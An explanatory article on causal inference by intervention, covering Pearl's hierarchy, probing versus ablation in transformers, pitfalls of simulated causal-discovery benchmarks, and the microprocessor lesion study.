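# Causal inference by intervention on neural networks and simulations: methods and limits

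## What it means to intervene on a program

Causal inference is the study of how to find out what causes what, and by how much. It developed around events that nobody can run twice, such as a patient taking a drug or a central bank setting a national interest rate. Researchers now also apply it to neural networks, the trained programs behind present-day artificial intelligence, and to simulations, which imitate some part of the world. An experimenter can stop such a program midway, change one value inside it, and let it continue with everything else as it was. This is an *intervention*, which means setting a variable in a system to a chosen value from outside while the rest of the system runs by its own rules.

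Intervention also provides a working definition of "cause". In *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, Millière and Buckner adopt the philosopher James Woodward's account, on which X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probabilities of its values, while all other variables stay fixed. Correlation is a weaker relation. A barometer reading predicts storms, but pushing the needle down doesn't cause one, because air pressure affects both the needle and the weather. Air pressure is a *confounder* here, a common cause that makes two variables vary together even if neither affects the other.

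### Seeing, setting and looking back

A program of three lines shows the difference in numbers. The function flip(p) returns 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise.

```
Z = flip(0.5)
X = Z if flip(0.9) else 1 - Z
Y = Z if flip(0.9) else 1 - Z
```

Consider a program with three lines. The first sets Z to 0 or 1 with equal probability. The second sets X to the value of Z with probability 0.9 and to the opposite value otherwise. The third sets Y from Z in the same way, using an independent draw. Suppose an observer can see X and Y but not Z. In 1,000 runs, X is 1 about 500 times. Z is 1 in about 450 of those runs, and Y is 1 in about 405 of these. Z is 0 in the other 50, and Y is 1 in about 5 of them. Y is therefore 1 in about 410 of the 500 runs with X = 1, or 82 per cent, compared with 18 per cent of the runs with X = 0, so X is a good predictor of Y. The experimenter then replaces the second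 line with X = 1 and runs the program another 1,000 times. Y is 1 in about 500 of them. Setting X = 0 instead gives the same result, because the third line doesn't use X.

Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into three kinds, and *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) works out the mathematics of their ordering. Questions of *association* concern what seeing X tells an observer about Y, written P(Y | X). Questions of *intervention* concern what Y would be if someone set X, written P(Y | do(X)). *Counterfactual* questions concern how a case that has already happened would have gone otherwise, such as whether a patient whose headache went away after an aspirin would have recovered without it. According to *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026), questions of intervention are typically about the future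 and counterfactual ones about the past.

Pearl gives all three a precise meaning by representing the system as a *structural causal model*. Such a model has background variables, whose values come from outside it, a probability distribution over them, and internal variables, each with a function that computes its value from background variables and other internal ones. The three-line program is such a model. Its three random draws are the background variables, and each line is the function for one internal variable. The *do-operator* edits the model. For example, do(X = 1) replaces the function for X with the constant 1 and leaves all the other functions and the background distribution unchanged. This cuts X off from Z, so any resulting change in Y must come through X. In the program, P(Y = 1 | X = 1) is 0.82 and P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is 0.5.

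The value of one variable can predict another with certainty even if setting the first has no effect on the second. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a game in which someone rolls two dice and reports only their sum and their difference. If the sum is 2, both dice show 1, so the difference must be 0. If the person instead announces a sum of 2 regardless of what the dice show, the difference is 0 with its usual probability of one in six.

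Their medical example is more troubling because seeing and setting lead to opposite conclusions about whether a drug helps. In the invented population, a quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. Resistant patients nearly always have high blood pressure, and doctors tend to prescribe the drug to patients with high blood pressure. The drug helps resistant patients and harms the others. Of those who take it, 74 per cent survive, compared with 32 per cent of those who do not. But if a health official gave the drug to everyone, 25 per cent would survive, compared with 40 per cent if the official withheld it from everyone. Resistance is the confounder because it affects both who is prescribed the drug and who survives.

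| | X = 1 seen | X = 0 seen | X = 1 set | X = 0 set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-line program: chance that Y = 1 | 82% | 18% | 50% | 50% |
| Drug model (X = 1 means treated): chance of survival | 74% | 32% | 25% | 40% |

The counterfactual questions have different answers again. Only about 2 per cent of the untreated patients who died would have lived with the drug, while almost 90 per cent of the untreated patients who survived would have died with it. Giving the drug to everyone would do great harm, but the doctors were choosing well whom to treat.

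Bareinboim and colleagues prove that this separation is the normal case. For almost every structural causal model, complete knowledge of the associations leaves some questions of intervention open, and complete knowledge of the interventions leaves some counterfactual questions open. A second program makes the first half of the theorem concrete:

```
X = flip(0.5)
Y = X if flip(0.82) else 1 - X
```

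This program has no Z, and X does affect Y. Its output has the same statistics as the first program's, including the 82 and 18 per cent, so observing X and Y cannot distinguish the two programs. But when X is set to 1, Y equals 1 in 82 per cent of runs of this program and 50 per cent of runs of the first.

Statisticians call the quantity a study is meant to measure the *estimand*, in this case P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)). It is *identifiable* if the available evidence, under stated assumptions, fixes it uniquely. Records of X and Y alone do not identify it, because two programs fit the records but give different values for it. A single experiment that sets X would identify it. Adding records of Z would too, assuming that X and Y have no other common cause and that Y does not affect X. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, call the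 set of hypotheses that the evidence cannot separate an *equivalence class*, and they ask researchers who study neural networks to state which class is consistent with their evidence.

### One unit, two outcomes

Experiments on people face a further obstacle. Suppose a unit u, such as a schoolchild, can receive either of two treatments, t or c. Its *potential outcomes* are Yₜ(u), the response after t, and Y꜀(u), the response after c. The causal effect of t on this unit, relative to c, is the difference Yₜ(u) − Y꜀(u). But nobody can observe both values on the same unit. For example, a fourth-grader who spends a year on a new arithmetic course cannot also spend that year on the old one. This is now usually called the *fundamental problem of causal inference*, the name Holland (1986) gave it in *Statistics and Causal Inference*.

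Holland describes two ways around the problem. The statistical way is to estimate the average effect over a population instead of the effect on a single unit. Experimenters assign units to t or c at random, so that the assignment is independent of everything else about the units, and compare the averages of the two groups. But the average effect may differ from the effect on every individual. Bareinboim and colleagues imagine two worlds. In one, half of all patients recover and the treatment has no effect on anyone. In the other, the treatment saves half the patients and kills the other half. In both worlds, 50 per cent of the patients in each group of a randomised trial recover.

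One approach, which Holland calls the scientific way, is to test the same unit twice. This assumes that the response does not depend on when the test happens and that the first test does not affect the second. Most people accept both assumptions for a light switch. They are much harder to accept for a patient because, as the blog post *The Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference* points out, the second treatment is a compound one: first the drug, then a wait, then no drug. Holland insists that careful work can make such assumptions plausible but never certain.

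With a program, the experimenter can observe both potential outcomes of the same run. The blog post's method is to run the program with one treatment, change the assignment statement and run it again. This works even if the program uses random numbers, because a computer ordinarily generates them with a deterministic procedure that starts from a number called the *seed*, and the same seed yields the same draws. The experimenter runs the program with seed 7 and records Y, then resets it, changes X, runs it with seed 7 again and records the new Y. In the three-line program, the two outcomes are equal for every seed. If Bareinboim and colleagues' two worlds were programs, the same procedure would distinguish them on the first patient.

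The reset has to be complete, and it is easy to get this wrong. If the experimenter replaces the second line of the program with X = 1, the program makes two random draws instead of three, and the third line receives the number that would have gone to X. Y then changes in 18 per cent of runs, although X has no effect on it. The experimenter can avoid this by letting the second line make its draw and then overwriting X. Parallel hardware can cause a similar error, because it may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next and round them differently.

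Much of ordinary machine learning already has this form. In one example from the blog post, the unit is a particular network with everything about its training fixed except the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps by which training adjusts the network. The engineer trains it at two learning rates and compares the errors. In another example, a learning agent in a given state can take three actions, and the experimenter runs the program from that state three times, once with each action, to compare the results.

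In software, unlike in a clinic, the experimenter can also read every variable, and can reveal Z by adding a line of code that prints it. The experimenter can also copy the whole system and run the copies any number of times. Neuroscientists intervene on brains too, and Millière and Buckner list drugs that target particular receptors, electrical stimulation, gene knockouts and neurons modified to respond to light. None of these methods sets one chosen cell to an exact value while everything else repeats exactly.

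Two of Holland's points also apply to software. First, an effect is always relative to an alternative, so "the effect of this part of the network" is undefined until someone specifies what replaces the part. Second, a claim about how a program behaves in general is about a population of inputs, which someone has to choose, so even an exact effect on one run isn't enough to establish it.

A *simulation* here is a program whose variables stand for things in the world and whose rules stand for the processes that connect them. A simulated epidemic might hold a list of healthy and infected people and a rule for who infects whom. Because it is a program, a researcher can run it with the schools closed, reset it, and run it again with them open. Whether the difference between the runs holds for a real epidemic depends on how closely the rules match the real processes.

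### The parts of a neural network

A neural network is also a program, but numbers learned from data, called *weights*, replace most of the hand-written rules. It computes in stages called *layers*, and one run from input to output is a *forward pass*. The number or vector that a part of the network computes on a given input is that part's *activation*. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) treats a small network as a structural causal model in which the input X determines the activations H₁, H₁ determines the activations H₂, and H₂ determines the output Y. The input is the only background variable, so the input and the intervention together determine every value in the network, and no random seed is needed. Setting one neuron in H₂ to zero applies the do-operator.

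Nearly all current language models are *transformers*. A transformer splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a vector. Every token position then has its own *residual stream*, a running vector that every component reads from and adds its output to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel. At any depth, it is the sum of the initial vector and the outputs of all the layers so far, and it does no processing of its own.

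Each layer has two kinds of components that add to the stream. *Attention heads* move information between positions. For each position, a head computes how much weight to give to that position and the ones before it, combines information from those positions using the weights, and adds the result to the stream. The heads in a layer work independently and in parallel. Each handles a narrow slice of the stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions out of what can be tens of thousands in a large model. The *feedforward* part of the layer (also called the MLP) then works on each position separately, adding vectors that depend on the patterns it detects in that position's vector. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers.

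At the end, the network converts the last position's vector into *logits*, one score for every token that could come next. Researchers often summarise these as a *logit difference*, the score for the right answer minus the score for a chosen wrong one. Millière and Buckner use the example prompt "The capital of France is", for which the logit difference could be the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Berlin".

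Because the stream is a sum and the final conversion is linear, the logits also split into a sum with one term for each component, as Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii (2024), in *Formulation*, their course notes on the transformer, explain. Leaving aside a step that rescales the vector,

logit difference = (w_Paris − w_Berlin) · (e + o₁ + o₂ + … + oₙ),

where e is the initial vector at the last position, each o is what one component added there, and the two w's are the weights that turn the stream into the two scores. One forward pass therefore gives every component's direct contribution, without any intervention. But a head in the third layer also changes what all later layers read, and the formula credits those knock-on effects to the later components. To measure the head's whole effect, somebody has to change its output and run the rest of the network again.

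Pearl's three kinds of question also apply to neural networks, and Joshi and colleagues illustrate them with a model that refuses harmful requests. Suppose a researcher can predict from a layer's activations whether the model will refuse. This association does not show that the layer causes the refusal, because an earlier layer may encode a confounder, some other concept that affects both the activations and the refusal. To intervene, the researcher replaces the activations with a fixed value and checks whether the refusal rate changes. The counterfactual question is what change to the activations would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that tricked it into a harmful answer.

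Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims about language models largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic for changes to a specified activation on a specified prompt, since the experimenter can make the change and run the prompt again. Their view fits changes to a *concept* much better, because experimenters cannot rerun a prompt with only the idea of harm removed until someone has shown which activations carry that idea.

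### What full access does not supply

Bareinboim and colleagues note that once a structural causal model is fully specified, every answer of all three kinds can be computed from it. They consider such complete knowledge rare, and most of causal inference exists because investigators know only parts of the model. Anyone who has the weights of a trained network does have this knowledge. They can read every connection and its weight, and compute the effect of any change to any activation, for any input.

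Networks are still opaque. Millière and Buckner remark that an entire language model could be written out as one enormous mathematical function, but that this would be useless for explaining what the model does in a particular context. Intervening on individual neurons does not help much either. According to *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026), such interventions reveal a causal link to all the neurons downstream, which merely reproduces the architecture the engineers designed.

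Researchers want a shorter causal description of the network, in terms that people can follow and use to predict or change its behaviour. Elhage and colleagues compare the task to reverse engineering a compiled program, which means turning the machine instructions that a computer executes back into source code that a programmer can read. The comparison is a little optimistic, because nobody wrote source code for a trained network and there is no guarantee that a short description exists.

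*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats an explanation as a *surrogate*, a simpler model that stands in for the network when answering certain causal questions. Its builder must choose which questions it should answer, what form it may take and how to score its errors. Several surrogates that contradict one another can then score equally well, so the problem of identifiability returns at the level of explanations, even when every weight is known. For example, the average effect of one attention head on the logit difference, over a given set of prompts and with a given replacement, has a single value that anyone with the weights can compute. But the same measurements may fit several competing claims about what the head does, such as the claim that it carries the identity of the country.

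## What observation alone shows, and how it compares with experiment

Researchers often start studying the inside of a neural network by running it on many texts, recording the activations and looking for patterns, without changing anything in the network. This is easy, but it can show only associations. Several groups have checked such findings by experiment, on networks and on other software, and compared the results.

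### Reading a network without changing it

A *probe* is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read a property off a network's activations. Joshi and colleagues give the example of sentiment. The researcher runs the network on texts labelled positive or negative, records the activation vector h at layer 12 for each text, and fits weights w and a number b so that

p = σ(w · h + b)

is close to 1 for positive texts and close to 0 for negative ones. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the probe classifies 92 per cent of new texts correctly, sentiment is *decodable* from layer 12. The network's own weights stay as they were throughout.

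Researchers can also correlate a single activation with something in the text or the output, without any training. But individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers first train a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few *features* from a list of thousands. They then use the passages that activate a feature most strongly to write a description of it, such as "names of cities", or have a language model do so. A good description predicts where the feature will be active in new text. Joshi and colleagues point out that such descriptions can score well even on random structure.

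### Why a readable property may go unused

Suppose a language model is choosing between "is" and "are", and one layer's activation consists of two numbers. The first, h₁, is +1 if the subject is plural and −1 if it is singular. The second, h₂, is +1 if the text is formal and −1 if it is informal. The later layers compute

logit difference ("are" minus "is") = 4h₁ + 0h₂.

A formality probe with weights (0, 1) classifies every text correctly, but reversing the sign of h₂ on every text does not change the network's output. The researcher fitted the probe's weights to the labels, while training fitted the network's weights to predict text, so the two sets of weights need not agree.

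A real network can easily contain information it doesn't use. Whatever information a word's initial vector contains stays in the residual stream until some component cancels it. The network may also use a property for a purpose other than the one under study. For example, formality may well help it choose between "purchase" and "buy", even though it doesn't help with choosing between "is" and "are".

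A probe can even succeed at a layer that doesn't hold the property. Suppose the layer contains only h₁, and 90 per cent of the formal texts in the researcher's collection have plural subjects while 90 per cent of the informal ones have singular subjects. A "formality" probe that reads h₁ is then right 90 per cent of the time. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives a more realistic case. A word's frequency correlates with its part of speech, so a probe for part of speech may be picking up frequency.

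Probes can also memorise, so a probe that labels nouns and verbs may only be recognising particular words. Researchers check for this with *control tasks*, which *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes. They give each word a random label and train the probe on those labels. If the probe does nearly as well on the random labels as on the real ones, its success on the real ones shows little about the network.

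A failed probe is not conclusive either. If the property is whether h₁ and h₂ have the same sign, a linear probe can classify at most three of the four sign combinations correctly, but later layers might still compute the property easily.

To test whether a network uses the information a probe reads, researchers remove that information from the network's activation vector h and let the rest of the network run. If w is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, they replace h with h − (w · h)w, which removes only the part of h that lies along w. Elazar and colleagues did this in 2021 under the name *amnesic probing*. They found that a probe's accuracy need not match the importance of the property for the task, as Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) recount in *Decodability is Not Causality*.

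### Reading and removing in the same network

In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) measured both what information could be read from a network and what the network used, on a task with a known solution. They trained small transformers, with two layers and one attention head per layer, on strings of nested brackets such as ( [ { } ] ). To predict a closing bracket, a network has to find the most recent unclosed opening bracket. Sharma and colleagues trained probes for the identity of that bracket, the depth (the number of brackets currently open) and the distance between two brackets in the nesting.

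The identity probe was right every time, and the depth probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.67 with the true depth. The distance probe's correlation was lower, at 0.35. Removing the depth directions from the residual stream did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Removing a two-dimensional part of the stream that the distance probe relied on did not reduce accuracy either, while removing two random dimensions lowered it by 20 percentage points on average.

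A single attention link did matter. When Sharma and colleagues blocked the head in the second layer from attending to the matching opening bracket, accuracy on widely separated pairs fell by 97 percentage points. Blocking a random link lowered it by 1.4 points.

The first removal made depth and distance look like h₂ in the example above, but an appendix to the study shows that the network does use them. A head's attention depends on comparing a *query* vector from the current position with *key* vectors from earlier positions, both computed from the residual stream. When Sharma and colleagues removed the probe's directions from the queries and keys, the share of attention on the right bracket dropped by 0.78 to 0.89, out of a possible 1. The first removal probably missed this because the probes read the output of the last layer, after the head has already attended to the bracket. A removal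 without effect therefore shows only that nothing after that point depends on the direction. These results also come from tiny networks, with about 135,000 weights, on a task that depends on finding one symbol.

Tiwari and colleagues studied a much larger model, Google's Gemma-2-9B, using a probe for whether a statement is true. Their prompts told the model to answer incorrectly. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations at one layer into 16,384 features. They then ranked the features by their alignment with the probe, and again by how strongly a small change in each would shift the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings.

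Over five repetitions, removing features that ranked high on both the probe's list and the sensitivity list changed the model's answer on 10.5 per cent of statements on average. Removing the same number of features that ranked high only on the probe's list changed 5.9 per cent, and removing random ones changed 1.0 per cent. In the main experiment, removing a larger set of shared features changed 27 per cent. The shared features were expected to have the largest effect, because the second list selects for sensitivity, but they could not be identified from the probe's weights alone. Removing probe-only features still changed the answer about six times as often as removing random ones, so a probe is a reasonable way to find candidates for an experiment.

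The gap also varies between layers and models. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that in Chameleon-7B, a model trained on images and text, a probe could tell two tasks apart perfectly at all 32 layers, but interventions had their largest effect at layer 5. The two tasks use different words, which is enough for the probe to distinguish them. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) compares four models on whether a concept's broader category is readable and whether editing it changes the next word. Llama 3.1 8B scored fairly well on both. In Qwen3 14B, the category was often readable, but edits had only a weak effect.

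### Conclusions that go beyond the evidence

Joshi and colleagues argue that researchers who write about the inside of language models often overlook this difference. A successful probe supports the claim that "sentiment is decodable from layer 12", but researchers then tend to write that the layer "encodes" or "represents" sentiment, which many readers will take to mean that the network uses it. Three rows from their table of methods show the pattern. A *circuit*, in the last row, is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers propose is responsible for a behaviour.

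| Method | What researchers hope to conclude | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | The features correspond to a unique set of concepts | Association: a sparse way of rewriting the activations that reproduces them well, with no proof that it is the only one |
| Automatic descriptions of features | The feature stands for the concept in its description | Association: the description predicts when the feature is active in new text |
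| Circuit discovery | The circuit is a key mediator of the behaviour | Intervention: disabling the circuit changes the behaviour on the tested prompts |

In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues graded 186 claims from 50 papers on Pearl's three levels, once for the method and once for the wording. The wording ranked above the method in 53.5 per cent of the 185 claims they could score, or 47.0 per cent if one excuses conventional phrases such as "the circuit". Language models did most of the grading, and they agreed only moderately with one another about the wording. The scheme is also strict, treating both "encodes" and "may encode" as counterfactual claims. Joshi and colleagues ask readers not to cite the figure as evidence that the findings are untrustworthy.

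Only 36 of the claims rested on observation alone, and 23 of these, nearly two-thirds, had wording two levels above the method. Most of the other gaps between wording and method came from experiments. Typically, the researchers had shown that changing a component affected behaviour on the tested prompts, and wrote that they had found *the* mechanism. Intervening therefore does not prevent overstatement, because an experiment that finds one route to a behaviour does not show whether there are others.

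### Software as a test for methods that only observe

Economists and epidemiologists often have only records to work with. *Causal discovery* algorithms take a table of such records and return a graph with an arrow from each cause to its effects. The records alone cannot determine which graph is correct, so the algorithms also need assumptions about the system that produced the records. It is hard to judge whether those assumptions are good enough without knowing the true effects.

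Gentzel, Garant and Jensen (2019), in *The Case for Evaluating Causal Models Using Interventional Measures and Empirical Data*, surveyed 111 conference and workshop papers on causal discovery from 2014 to 2018. Of the 91 that reported an evaluation, only five tested an algorithm's predictions against the effects of interventions in a real system. Gentzel and colleagues proposed running such tests on software that other people had built for practical purposes. They chose the Postgres database, the Java Development Kit (a set of tools for building and running programs) and requests to web sites.

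For Postgres, they took 11,252 queries that users had written and ran each one under all eight combinations of three settings, such as whether the database has an index to speed up searches. The 90,016 results include every potential outcome of every query. They then hid most of the results, keeping one setting for each query. They picked it with a probability that depended on a feature of the query, much as a database administrator might choose settings after looking at the query. The remaining data are confounded in the way ordinary records are, and estimates made from them can be checked against the full set of results.

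To score an algorithm, Gentzel and colleagues compared the true distribution P of an outcome o under a setting t with the algorithm's estimate P̂, using the total variation distance:

TVD = ½ Σₒ |P(o | do(t)) − P̂(o | do(t))|.

Suppose a setting makes 80 per cent of queries fast and 20 per cent slow, but the algorithm predicts 60 and 40 per cent. The distance is ½(0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2. A perfect prediction would have a distance of 0.

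They next tested whether artificial data would have led to the same conclusions. They fitted a causal model to the real data, generated artificial data from the model, and ran three well-known algorithms, PC, GES and MMHC, on both. For the web requests, the algorithms ranked in the same order on both datasets. For Postgres, the ranking changed, and the ranking on the artificial data also depended on how the researchers had built the model. Someone who tested only on artificial data could have recommended the wrong algorithm for Postgres.

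The choice of score also affects how methods rank. Researchers usually count the wrong arrows in the graph a method produces. On 30 random graphs, GES did no better than its rivals by this count but predicted the effects of interventions most accurately. In the software data, leaving out true arrows harmed these predictions two to five times as much as adding false ones, although the count weights both errors equally.

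The test is easier for the algorithms in one respect, because the experimenters recorded the feature that influenced the choice of setting, which is a confounder. Medical records may omit confounders.

### Simulated data that give away the answer

Of the 91 papers in that survey, 74 used artificial data. Researchers usually generate them by drawing a random graph, giving each arrow a random strength and adding noise. In *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021) warn that such data can contain an unintended clue to the causal order. (A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is a set of arrows that never lead back to where they started.) Two variables are enough to see it:

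```
A = N_A
B = 1.5 * A + N_B
```

If A = N_A and B = 1.5 * A + N_B, where N_A and N_B are independent noise with variance 1, then A has variance 1 and B has variance 1.5² × 1 + 1 = 3.25. B's variance combines the scaled variance of A with the variance of B's own noise. A third variable, C = 1.5 * B + N_C, with independent noise of the same variance, would have variance 1.5² × 3.25 + 1, or about 8.3. Sorting these variables by variance therefore puts them in causal order without any causal reasoning.

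The rule fails when the units change. If A is a length recorded in centimetres instead of metres, its variance becomes 10,000, and the rule then implies that B causes A. *Standardising* the data, which means rescaling every variable to variance 1, removes any information the variances held about the causal order.

To measure the problem, Reisach and colleagues defined *varsortability*, the share of directed paths in the graph that lead from a variable with lower variance to one with higher variance. Sorting by variance gives a correct causal order when varsortability is 1 and is no better than guessing when it is 0.5. Varsortability averaged more than 0.94 in their simulations of linear systems, which used settings common in the literature. They also wrote a simple method that sorts the variables by variance and then regresses each one on those before it. It matched NOTEARS and GOLEM, two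 algorithms with strong published results, on the usual benchmarks. NOTEARS and GOLEM no longer recovered the graph when the data were standardised.

Standardising is an easy fix, but it does not remove every clue to the causal order. *A Scale-Invariant Sorting Criterion to Find a Causal Order* (2023) shows that in many simulations, the fraction of a variable's variance that the other variables can explain tends to rise along the causal order. Standardising does not change this fraction. Other groups then proposed new ways of generating data to control such patterns.

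The graph's structure can also give clues to the causal order. *A Topological Sorting Criterion for Random Causal Directed Acyclic Graphs* (Reisach, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) counts each variable's *relatives*, which are the variable itself, its direct and indirect causes, and everything that any of these affects. If A and C both cause B, then A has two relatives (A and B), C has two (C and B), and B has all three. This number never falls from cause to effect, and it mostly rises in the kinds of random graph that researchers commonly use. An algorithm can estimate a variable's number of relatives by counting the variables that correlate with it. Standardising and three newer repairs leave this pattern largely intact because they change the numbers attached to the arrows, not the arrows themselves. Reisach and colleagues suggest generating graphs with the structure of a time series instead,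 where the researcher can control the pattern.

Recent benchmarks at least check for the problem. *Composable Causality* (2026) measured an average varsortability of 0.93 in its raw data and added a standardised version. In one test case, standardising the data cut an algorithm's F₁ score from 1.00 to 0.44. The F₁ score combines the share of the algorithm's arrows that are right with the share of true arrows it finds. However, most of the graphs' arrows were not exposed to the shortcut, and performance on the standardised data stayed well above chance. *CausalArena* (2026) instead varies the data generator, using 1,000 configurations drawn from 10 families of graphs and 16 families of mechanisms, so that no single hidden regularity is present throughout the test.

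*Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards* (Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald, 2026) questions the aim of removing these patterns. Causal discovery always depends on assumptions that data cannot confirm, so sortability could be stated as one of them and used. The case against doing this with variance is fairly clear, since variance changes with the units. The number of relatives is harder to judge. Among the real-world graphs that Reisach and colleagues examined in 2026, agreement between this number and the causal order ranged from 0.5, which is useless, to 0.96. A researcher could reasonably rely on it in a field where there are grounds to expect strong agreement, but a high score on random graphs is not enough to expect it.

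### Observing and damaging a known processor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the standard methods of brain research to the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and Commodore 64 computers. Engineers understand this chip at every level. It fetches an instruction, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding the contents of two small stores called registers. Circuits called adders do the addition. They are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall on an exact simulation of the chip's 3,510 transistors.

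They began with observation, treating each switch of a transistor from off to on like the firing of a nerve cell. The activity of some transistors depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel on the screen. Researchers would say that a brain cell with this pattern is "tuned" to brightness. But none of the five transistors shown in the paper is directly related to brightness. The pattern probably comes from differences between stages of the game, which would make the stage a confounder.

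Activity averaged over regions of the chip showed rhythms much like those of a brain, but these were by-products of the computation. Jonas and Kording also tried *Granger causality*, which tests whether adding one signal's past to another's improves predictions of the second signal. It found some real influences, such as that of the registers on the accumulator (the register that holds results), but for Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. They also condensed the activity of all 3,510 transistors into six signals. Some of these matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Both are real parts of the design, but finding them reveals little about how the chip processes information.

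Then they intervened. They forced each transistor permanently on, one at a time, and checked whether each game still reached its first frame.

| Games that failed to start | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(The published figures add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.) The lesions revealed causal facts that observation had not. Unlike a tuning curve, a lesion shows whether a game needs a transistor, at least for this way of disabling the transistor and this test of success.

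If disabling a transistor stops only Donkey Kong, that result depends as much on the choice of games as on the transistor. Jonas and Kording call it "grossly misleading" to conclude that this is a "Donkey Kong transistor", because the transistors carry out simple functions such as addition, which any program may need. Suppose a transistor helps an adder carry a 1 into the highest digit, and of the three games tested, only Donkey Kong's start-up code performs an addition with that carry. Disabling the transistor would stop Donkey Kong and leave the other two running, but it would also stop any fourth game that needed the same carry.

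Jonas and Kording accept that a chip differs greatly from a brain, but they see little reason to expect the same methods to do better on brains. A chip also differs from a trained network because engineers designed it in orderly parts, which should make it easier to analyse.

The lesion experiment tests 10,530 combinations of transistor and game to see whether the game starts with that transistor stuck on. The results do not identify an adder. To explain how the chip works, a researcher also needs a hypothesis about what groups of transistors compute together, and experiments that isolate that computation. Jonas and Kording suggest running code that repeats one arithmetic operation, so that every lesion tests the same function. They also remark that anyone who knew that processors contain adders could have looked for one. Neural network researchers can practise this kind of search on small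 networks compiled from programs they wrote.

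## Removing a part: ablation

*Ablation* means disabling a component of a neural network, such as an attention head, much as Jonas and Kording disabled transistors. Researchers run the network on a set of inputs, then run it again on the same inputs after replacing the component's output with an uninformative value. They let everything downstream recompute and compare the results of the two runs.

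Write A(x) for the component's output on input x, M(x) for the network's prediction, and M(x; A = a) for its prediction when someone sets that output to a. The measured importance of the component is

Δ = average loss of M(x; A = a) − average loss of M(x),

where the loss is a number that grows as the predictions get worse.

### What to put in its place

Later layers need a vector from the component as input, so an experimenter who removes the component has to supply a replacement. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) compares the usual ways to choose it and adds a new one, optimal ablation. In the table, E stands for an average over a dataset.

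| Ablation | Value that replaces A(x) | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | What happens if the component outputs nothing? |
| Mean | E[A(X′)] | What happens if it gives its average output on every input? |
| Resample | A(X′), for another input X′ drawn at random | What happens if it responds to an unrelated input? |
| Optimal | the constant a* that minimises E[loss of M(X; A = a)] | How well can the rest of the network do without information from it about the input? |

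Suppose a neuron's activation h is 6 on true statements and 4 on false ones, half the statements are true, and the later layers compute

logit difference ("True" minus "False") = h − 5.

The intact network outputs +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. Mean ablation sets h to 5, which gives an output of 0, neutral between the two answers. Resample ablation gives +1 or −1 at random. Zero ablation gives −5 for every statement, so the network answers "False" with far more confidence than the intact network ever does. The best constant for h here is also the mean, 5, but in a real network the two usually differ.

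Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can harm performance. *Deletion* is the loss of the information that A(x) carried. *Spoofing* is the effect of misleading information in the replacement, such as the strong signal for "False" above. Optimal ablation minimizes spoofing because any replacement chosen without regard to the input is either a constant or a random mixture of constants, and the average loss of a mixture cannot be lower than the loss of its best member. If another method that ignores the input gives a larger Δ, the excess must come from spoofing. No formula gives a*, so Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust it in small steps that reduce the loss. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, allows up to 1,000 such steps for each component.

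The choice of replacement value makes a large difference in practice. Li and Janson ablated the attention heads and feedforward layers of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, on prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the answer is "John". For the median component, the Δ from optimal ablation was 11 per cent of the Δ from zero ablation, 18 per cent of that from resampling and 33 per cent of that from mean ablation. By this measure, most of the harm from zero ablation was due to spoofing. The ranking of components by Δ also changed. Li and Janson compared each method's ranking with one from a more careful replacement, the component's output on the same prompt with different names. The rank correlation was 0.91 for optimal ablation and 0.59 for zero ablation.

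Optimal ablation can underestimate a neuron's importance, because the constant can carry information about the dataset. If 95 per cent of the statements were true, a constant that favoured "True" would do almost as well as the neuron, and the neuron would look unimportant.

### What a drop in performance supports

If performance falls, the network needed the component's output, though this may not hold for other inputs or another replacement. For example, a neuron might output 5 on every statement, with later layers relying on that constant. Zero ablation would then change the answers. Mean ablation would have no effect, because the neuron carries no information about the statement and its mean is also 5.

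Performance can drop after an ablation even if the removed component does not compute the behaviour. An attention head may only copy a finished answer from one token position to another, and removing it would still cause a large drop. A component may also do a general job that many behaviours need, like the transistors whose loss stopped Donkey Kong from running. If performance does not drop, the result is even harder to interpret, because other components may do the same job.

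### Several parts that can do the same job

A network with three parts might produce a behaviour whenever at least two of them are intact. Removing any one part then has no effect, because the other two suffice. A researcher who tests one part at a time would conclude that none of them matters, even though removing any two stops the behaviour.

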